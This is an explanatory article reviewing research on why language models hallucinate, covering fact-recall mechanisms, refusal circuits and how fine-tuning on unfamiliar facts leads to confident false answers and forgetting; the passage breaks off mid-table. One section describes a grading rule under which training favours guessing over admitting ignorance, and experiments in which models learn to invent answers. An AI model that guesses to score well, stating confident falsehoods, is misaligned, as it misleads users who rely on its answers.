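# Language-model hallucinations that fact-recall mechanisms do not explain

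## What is fact recall in a language model, and what does it leave unexplained?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them factual questions every day. Some of the answers are hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Over the past six years, researchers have looked inside these networks to learn how a question leads to a stored answer, a process they call fact recall. Many hallucinations are failures of that process. Others come from what developers taught the model after its main training, a mistake the model has already written, the random draw that picks each word, or a scoring rule that rewards guessing.

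### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text *s*, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token *y* in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores *f*(*s*, *y*) into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(f(s,y)/T\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(s,y')/T\big)}$$

The number *T* is the temperature. Suppose that after the question "In which country is Milan?" the logits are 5 for "Italy", 3 for "Spain" and 2 for "France", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "Italy" is then 84% at *T* = 1, 63% at *T* = 2 and 98% at *T* = 0.5. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the limit of the formula as *T* approaches zero.

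The logits depend on the network's weights, which come from training, usually in three stages. Pre-training, the longest, adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the actual next token in a very large body of text. The text is far too large for the network to memorize in full. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) puts the training text of Olmo-7B, an open model, at about 3 trillion tokens, several hundred for each of its weights. Supervised fine-tuning then uses example prompts paired with desired answers to turn a network that only completes documents (a base model) into one that responds to a user. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

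### From "Milan" to "Italy"

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) transforms what is already at the position and adds the result. The model makes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position, so "Italy" has to get there from wherever the network stores it.

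An early proposal was that language models store facts in their feed-forward layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each unit in such a layer pairs a key, which matches some pattern in the input, with a value, which raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues then looked for where facts enter the computation, using a method they named causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens, so that the network lost most of its information about the subject. They then repeated the noisy run with one hidden state restored to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

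Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward output at that token contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers take in a subject and output its memorised properties, which attention then copies to the last token. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and found the largest gap between feed-forward and attention effects in layers 3 to 10.

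To test their interpretation, Meng and colleagues edited one feed-forward layer so that the network would give a new answer about a subject, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edited network gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard editing benchmark. But Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that an edit can also succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact, so a successful edit does not prove that the edited layer stored the fact.

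A different kind of intervention gives the order of events. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and GPT-J and watched the right answer's probability fall. Their results divide recall into three steps, which for the Milan question would run as follows:

1. **Enrichment.** Early and middle feed-forward layers load the state at "Milan" with things associated with the city. In GPT-2, close to half of the 50 tokens that such a subject state favours most are attributes of the subject, and switching off the early feed-forward layers cuts that rate by about 88%.
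2. **Relation.** The last position picks up that the question concerns a country. Blocking attention to the non-subject words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, attention from the last position to "Milan" pulls out "Italy". Blocking it lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The third step selects among many candidate tokens. In the subject's own state, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average, and after extraction it ranked first. Attention performed such an extraction in 68% of the GPT-2 queries. Most of the prompts put the subject before the relation, unlike the Milan question, but Geva and colleagues found that the relation arrived before the subject regardless of their order in the sentence.

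Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) refined this picture in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in the model Pythia-2.8b and found several mechanisms whose outputs add up. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) promote facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Other heads promote countries in general, with little regard to the subject. The model answers "Italy" because both groups promote it. If a model had almost no information about a town, the second group would still promote countries, which may be why wrong answers so often have the right form.

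The location of fact recall also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence that recall involves enrichment followed by extraction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it happens in any fixed location.

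### Familiar names and the default refusal

Fact recall does not determine whether a chat model answers a question or declines. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what does, using Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. A direction with a recognisable meaning is called a feature. The researchers asked the models about players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if a model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones.

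These features affect whether the model answers or refuses. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the subject in the heads that extract attributes, which links refusal to recall. The added vectors were about twice the size of the hidden state, so the experiments are better evidence that the features can control refusal than of how much they do so in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, and infer that chat fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

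In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Familiar entities activate other features that suppress the group. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. "Milan" would presumably lead to the same suppression as "Michael Jordan". Anthropic called declining by default counter-intuitive, since pre-training alone rewards a plausible guess.

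Not every model refuses by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and found that the model attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It failed on about two thirds of the obscure older questions and refused none of them.

### Errors that the account explains

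A model may lack the fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 16 models recall scholarly references and found that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in the training data. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality. At its lower end, the models fabricate references from a template. If the subject were a small village instead of Milan, enrichment would add little.

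A model may also contain a fact but fail to extract it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the share of errors due to each failure on about 80,000 fill-in queries. They read the feed-forward output at the subject in every layer. They classed an error as missing knowledge if the right answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, and as failed extraction otherwise.

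| Model | Accuracy | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from failed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The shares depend on a generous cut-off, the top 1% of tokens. In Llama-2 that is 320 tokens, so an answer ranked 300th counts as retrieved. Later work such as *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) covers the related case of answers that a network encodes but does not output.

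The refusal circuit can also fail when a familiar name triggers an answer with no knowledge behind it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues found that the known-entity features were weakly active on Karpathy's name. When they inhibited those features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. The case study is convincing, but it is only one case, and their tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the unknown-name features was also not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they describe is incomplete.

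### What the account takes as given

The design of these experiments limits what they can explain. Yu and colleagues, for example, used an already trained network, gave it a short prompt that did not include the start of an answer, took the most probable capitalised token as the answer, and left the network no way to decline. Each of these choices holds constant a factor that can produce a falsehood by itself.

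A trace of a model's computation does not explain how training produced the weights. It can show that the state at "Milan" contains too little about Italy, but not whether pre-training never supplied the fact or later fine-tuning damaged it. It also cannot identify the training examples that taught a model to attempt the kinds of questions it lacks answers to.

The text already written affects which word is most likely to come next. If a model has begun its reply with "Milan, one of Spain's largest cities, lies in", the most likely next word may be "Spain", even if the model answers correctly when simply asked which country Milan is in. Sun and colleagues give a milder example from Olmo-7B. In a passage about a singer born in New York, adding a sentence saying he had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" a more likely continuation, because John wrote songs for that film.

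Sampling can produce a false answer even when recall has worked, in the sense that "Italy" is the top answer. With the logits assumed above, a model sampled at temperature 1 names a country other than Italy about 16% of the time.

**The learned policy of answering or abstaining.** If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training on that score favours guessing. The default-refusal circuit explains how a finished model switches between answering and refusing, but training determines how that switch is set. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third. Kazei attributes this difference to training, which for Llama 3 models included a stage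 that taught them to refuse questions they got confidently wrong. How human-feedback training affects hallucination more generally is still in dispute, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

These four sources overlap. The policy of answering or abstaining is also in the weights, and a badly sampled token becomes part of the existing text when the model generates the next one. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes by whether they arise in data, training or use, and likewise warn that one hallucination can pass through several stages.

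### What counts as a hallucination

Studies of these sources do not all count the same errors as hallucinations. Some work on fine-tuning counts only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, such as when a model correctly answered "Italy" before fine-tuning and answers "Spain" afterwards. This excludes a made-up birthplace for someone the model never had any information about.

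Research on summaries instead identifies hallucinations by comparing a claim with its source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this usage back to machine translation. Under this usage, if a news article mentions Milan without naming its country, a summary that adds "in Italy" contains a hallucination, even though the addition is true.

The broadest usage of "hallucination" covers a confident falsehood on any question. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami, instead of Jon Fosse, as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) defines the term similarly, as confident and plausible statements that are factually incorrect. Yu and colleagues do not require confidence. They exclude queries for which none of the model's 50 most likely tokens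 is capitalised. For the rest, they count a hallucination whenever the most likely capitalised token does not begin the right answer.

Liu and colleagues propose to reconcile these usages by having each study state what it takes as true, what information the model had access to, and which source prevails when sources conflict. This would show how the studies differ, but their percentages still would not be comparable. The treatment of refusals alone can change a total substantially. Qwen3-1.7B did not correctly answer 549 of Kazei's 784 questions, but 147 of those responses were refusals and 402 were false answers.

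## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts make a model hallucinate?

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning causes hallucinations when the examples contain facts the model did not learn in pre-training. The people who write the examples usually cannot tell which facts those are. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman illustrated the problem with a training question that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model learned the answer, "Solo", in pre-training, the example trains it to output a fact it has stored. If not, the example trains it to answer without any basis, even though the answer is true. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for the same reason, since ChatGPT has stored more facts than they have.

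In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Yoav Goldberg (2023) argues that when a model doesn't know the answer to a training question, it may memorise that one pair, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make answers up. In Goldberg's words, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". Leo Gao had made a related argument earlier, in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021), that imitating a human expert distorts a model's confidence when the expert knows more than the model does.

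Neither Schulman nor Goldberg supported the conjecture with an experiment, and some readers of Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that in OpenAI's 2022 results for InstructGPT, models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than the base model. Those results concerned tasks such as summarising a supplied text, whereas the conjecture is about questions that a model answers from memory. Another reader argued that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the network can store the new fact, as it does in pre-training.

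### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from Wikidata facts such as birthplaces and capitals. The questions are closed-book, so the model must answer from its weights, without documents or search.

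The test depends on knowing which facts the model has before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues estimated this with a method they named SliCK. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each of which opened with four other questions of the same kind and their answers, chosen at random. From each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

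| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but sometimes the model answers "Belmopan") | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist; greedy answers include "Actor") | 17% |
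| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County; answers include "Louisiana" and "Texas") | 36% |

The Unknown label seems reliable, since the models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly even after fine-tuning. The scoring is a little harsh because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. In a sample of 100 answers that did not match, ten were paraphrases or gave a place or thing at a different level of detail.

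Gekhman and colleagues preferred real facts to invented ones because most new facts concern subjects already in the model's training data. An invented birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would overwrite a fact the model already has rather than add a new one.

Every fine-tuning set contained 6,142 questions with their correct answers, drawn from 12 relations such as place of birth ("Where was X born?"). The researchers varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all and kept the mix of relations constant. No subject or answer in the training set appeared in the test set, so a model could answer test questions only with facts from pre-training. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers also noted the epoch at which accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually between the fifth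 and the tenth, which is where early stopping would end training.

### The harm comes late

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). By the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model fine-tuned on specialist material answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

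The Unknown examples did almost no harm before the model learned them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed them from each training set, test accuracy with early stopping hardly changed. But after 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than models trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy from the extra epochs, so long training alone does not explain the loss.

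The largest losses came from training on Unknown examples only. Test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, and on MaybeKnown questions from 52.9% to 36.6%. HighlyKnown questions make up about a quarter of the test set, so their decline alone lowered overall accuracy by about 9 points. Small gains on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions offset about 2 points of the loss.

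Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression over all their training sets and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of Known examples the model has learned, and *u* is the share made up of Unknown examples it has learned. The regression explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy. Suppose a training set is half Known and half Unknown, and at the early stop the model has learned 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half (these fractions are illustrative). Then *k* = 0.45 and *u* = 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. After 50 epochs the model has learned everything, so *k* and *u* are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. The measured accuracies for such a set were 43.0% and 38.8%. These predictions are 2 to 3 points too low, but the size of the drop is about right.

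Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. It dropped by up to 6 points on seven relations that the researchers had held out, compared with up to 14 points on the relations used in training. For example, a model that had learned where unfamiliar places are located could become worse at saying who founded a company.

### Better training examples

If Unknown examples do harm, HighlyKnown ones might seem the best choice. To find out, Gekhman and colleagues trained on one category at a time, and also on the natural mix of all four. These are the resulting test accuracies, in per cent:

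| Training examples | All questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | MaybeKnown questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave the best result, and most of the advantage over HighlyKnown examples came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost 10 points higher. This is probably because the model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly whatever the prompt, so training on them has little to improve. A MaybeKnown example trains the model to give an answer that it has stored but does not produce reliably. This fits the researchers' view that models acquire facts mostly in pre-training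 and that fine-tuning mainly improves how they use those facts.

The same results suggest two ways to avoid the damage. Early stopping needs only a development set, but it works less well when one training run covers many tasks that peak at different times. Filtering out the Unknown examples protects the model even in a long run, but sorting the whole dataset meant generating more than 15 million answers, 170 for each question. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has nevertheless taken up the idea, aligning the fine-tuning data of its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pre-training.

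Filtering also removes examples that could teach a model to admit ignorance, so Gekhman and colleagues tried keeping the Unknown examples, which made up half of the training set, and replacing their answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all test questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined 41%. The model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling therefore removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct ones by about 7 points. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%, although the model declined slightly more often.

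### A narrower result than the conjecture

Gekhman and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which is reasonable in their setting. The models trained on ordinary answers never declined a question, so every miss was a false answer, apart from the occasional correct paraphrase. The Unknown test questions stayed unknown, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from questions the model could answer before. They therefore measured factual forgetting, the loss of a correct answer that the model used to give.

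Schulman and Goldberg also worried that a model would learn to invent an answer when it should say that it does not know. An experiment in which the model cannot decline to answer provides little evidence about this. PaLM 2-S gave false answers to Unknown questions both before and after fine-tuning. The relabelling experiment tests the worry more directly, because changing only the answers attached to Unknown examples changed whether the model attempted a question. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic those attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

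The study covers only one model and very short answers. Its fifty epochs of training are far more than the one to five typical of fine-tuning, and the Unknown examples were close to harmless when training stopped early. On this evidence alone, a developer who trains briefly could reasonably ignore the problem.

### Other models and shorter training

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The smallest model lost about 15 points on known facts. It also fell 7.4 points from its peak when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset.

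The effect of training length is less clear. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large drops in accuracy after only a few epochs. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. To make 2,000 of these people known to Qwen2.5-1.5B, they first continued its pre-training on short biographies, reworded up to 50 times. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about half of the known people and kept the other half for testing. In each of four further versions, they replaced the people in one type of question, such as all the birth-year questions, with people the model had not seen.

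Accuracy on the affected type fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. The other three types, whose training questions were still about known people, lost at most about 3 points. On a separate test of real EntityQuestions facts, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts, accuracy on the affected type fell by 37% of its original value. Larger models trained on invented people also lost accuracy on the affected type after a single epoch, by 81% of the original value in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B.

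Some of these losses may come from a lack of training on known facts rather than from damage done by the unknown ones. The comparison model was trained on known facts for every type of question, while the altered model was trained only on unknown facts for one type. Gekhman and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their own study by deleting the Unknown examples. The drop on real EntityQuestions facts is smaller, but a lack of training is less likely to explain it.

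The results also fit poorly with the regression, in which each newly learned Unknown fact adds a little harm. The small Qwen model had learned about half of the unknown training facts after three epochs and more than 95% after 20. Yet the loss on the affected type was 52% after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after 20. Gekhman and colleagues used a different model and picked the best epoch instead of a fixed one, so it is unclear why unknown facts were nearly harmless early in that model's training but harmful here.

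The effect may depend partly on how the unknown facts are distributed. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of one question type with unknown facts, and either kept the remaining known facts of that type or removed them. With the known facts kept, accuracy declined gradually and dropped sharply only once unknown facts dominated. Accuracy fell severely with even a small number of unknown facts when the known ones were removed. A dataset of mostly familiar facts could therefore still reduce accuracy if it contains one topic that is entirely new to the model.

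Dang and colleagues also tested questions that require a few steps of reasoning, such as giving the odd-positioned letters of a person's major. When the training examples for this task used unknown people, accuracy on it fell from 70.7% to 14.1%, and accuracy on the plain question "What did this person study?" fell from 29.7% to 19.0%. Accuracy on two other reasoning tasks about majors did not fall.

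In a further experiment by Dang and colleagues, using the format of pre-training did not protect the model, which counts against the objection that a network can safely store new facts if training resembles pre-training. They fed the model the same questions as continuous text, as in pre-training. With few weight updates the harm was mild, and accuracy on birth years fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. With many small updates it fell from 41.9% to 1.9%.

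Dang and colleagues found that the order of fine-tuning examples affected how much unknown facts reduced a model's accuracy. They trained a model on unknown facts of every type and then finished with a small batch of known facts, a procedure they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order gave a worse result. Even a 5% batch helped, as did a batch that left out one type of fact. This quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge that seemed forgotten was still in the weights.

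### Forgetting without unknown facts

Training on partly known facts can also weaken a model's recall of facts it knew well. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown questions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0%, but 9% of the questions that had been HighlyKnown dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. In Llama 3 8B, only 1% did. Noise in the sorting does not explain the 9% drop, because no questions dropped that far when the researchers tested the original model twice.

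Li and colleagues also report that about 11% of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions moved to a higher category without any training on them. Chance matters more here, since 5% moved up when the researchers retested the untrained model. A second round of training, which added newly improved questions and repeated some HighlyKnown ones, raised accuracy only to 33.8%. Training for 25 epochs in the first round lowered accuracy to 30.5%, so even MaybeKnown examples can reduce accuracy in a long training run.

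A model can also forget facts that it learned during fine-tuning. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, trained models on 2,000 unfamiliar trivia facts until they answered every one correctly, and then fine-tuned them on a second dataset. Accuracy on the trivia fell to 39.8% on average when the second dataset contained more unfamiliar facts, and to 57.9% when it contained code, mathematics or chat. Unfamiliar facts therefore caused more forgetting on average, but the results varied widely between datasets. A set of school mathematics problems reduced accuracy to 9.4%, while one set of unfamiliar facts left it at 68.6%.

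How new facts are presented may matter as much as whether they are new. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. The model retained the first fact in 8–9% of cases when they taught the ten later facts by repeating a single statement, and in 44–48% when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, each Unknown example was one question and answer, repeated up to 50 times, so presenting the same facts in more varied ways might have done less damage.

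## Why does learning new facts produce false answers?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why fine-tuning on unknown facts harms a model. The first, which Schulman and Goldberg suspected, is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has an answer stored. The second is that storage is limited, so new facts take up room in the weights that old facts were using. The third is interference, in which writing a new fact damages old facts whose subjects have similar representations in the network.

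The explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is a habit, false answers should resemble the answers in the training examples, and the names of the unknown subjects should make little difference. If storage runs out, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. If the cause is interference, the damage should mainly affect related facts. Learning about a few thousand new towns could damage what the model knows about real towns, while learning far more facts about unrelated things could do almost no harm.

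### Guesses copied from unfamiliar examples

A model that has no basis for the answer to a training question can still reduce its training loss. It can learn what the answers to such questions tend to be and spread its probability accordingly. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as the one distribution of responses that minimises the total loss *L* over the unfamiliar examples:

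$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the training signal for example *i*. In supervised fine-tuning, this signal is the desired answer, so the blind guess is the mix of desired answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues hypothesised that a fine-tuned model defaults to this mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

The tests of this idea used Llama 2 7B. The first used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter less than about 70% probability, and half of the training set was unfamiliar. One model trained on data whose answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The other trained on data that kept this even spread for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured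 the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second model's approached half B and half C.

The second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

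- The first saw the true answer to every question, and gave more and more false answers as test questions became less familiar.
- The second saw "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question. It answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and increasingly declined the unfamiliar ones.
- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but without regard to familiarity. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

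The third model is a control that rules out the possibility that a model declines simply because its training data contains many refusals. Whether it declines depends on which questions the refusals are paired with, so the network must have some internal signal of familiarity that fine-tuning can connect to a response. The known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models are plausible candidates for this signal.

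Kang and colleagues observed the same pattern in reward models, which score another model's answers, and in models trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards for abstaining. A reward model rated any answer to an unfamiliar question as correct if its unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, and as false if they were all false. To apply this to longer texts, the researchers trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, many of which contained facts that Llama 2 could not check, and another on Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. They then used each reward model to fine-tune Llama 2 by reinforcement learning.

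| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

*Sam and Friends* was a television puppet show. When prompted for its premise, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The model in the last row described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and closer to the truth.

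These experiments support the conjecture about habit well, but they concern questions that the model had never been able to answer. They do not explain why a model that used to place Milan in Italy would stop doing so. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and leaves partly familiar ones open.

### How much a model can store

The storage explanation starts from a measured limit on how much a network can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated the fewest bits that could encode the facts each network had learned. The networks held about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, almost regardless of their size and shape, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store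 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 2-bit figure with a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Limited memory can cause confident errors as well as gaps in knowledge. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a lower limit on the error rate of a learner with fixed memory. One part of that limit comes from facts the learner never saw, and another from facts it saw but could store only approximately. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* proves a related theorem that, when memory is limited, the best strategy for telling true statements from false ones gives high confidence to some false statements, even with perfect training data.

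Both results concern a network's total capacity, and fine-tuning uses very little of it. Choosing one of 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so the countries of a million new places need roughly 8 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's higher rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store about 3 billion bits. Storage could still be the problem if pre-training had already filled the network, since every new fact would then have to displace something. But in that case, the names of the new places should not matter.

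### Forgetting requires learning the new facts

Kaplan and colleagues ran a series of experiments to separate the three explanations. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts classed as well known to the model and 8,000 classed as unknown, using Gekhman and colleagues' method. They tested it on other well-known facts of the same four kinds, such as the country of a place or the language of a book. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off afterwards. Accuracy did not show this decline when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

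Accuracy fell more on facts the model had only partly learned, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown questions. Training only on well-known facts largely prevented this, but it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from around 16% to 4–5%, whereas the mixed training set left it at about 14%. Filtering out unknown examples can therefore make a model worse at recalling facts it has barely learned.

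Next, Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the weights and froze the rest. If feed-forward layers store most facts, a model that can change only its attention layers should learn the question format but few new facts. These are the final accuracies:

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
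| Feed-forward, output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward, all | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

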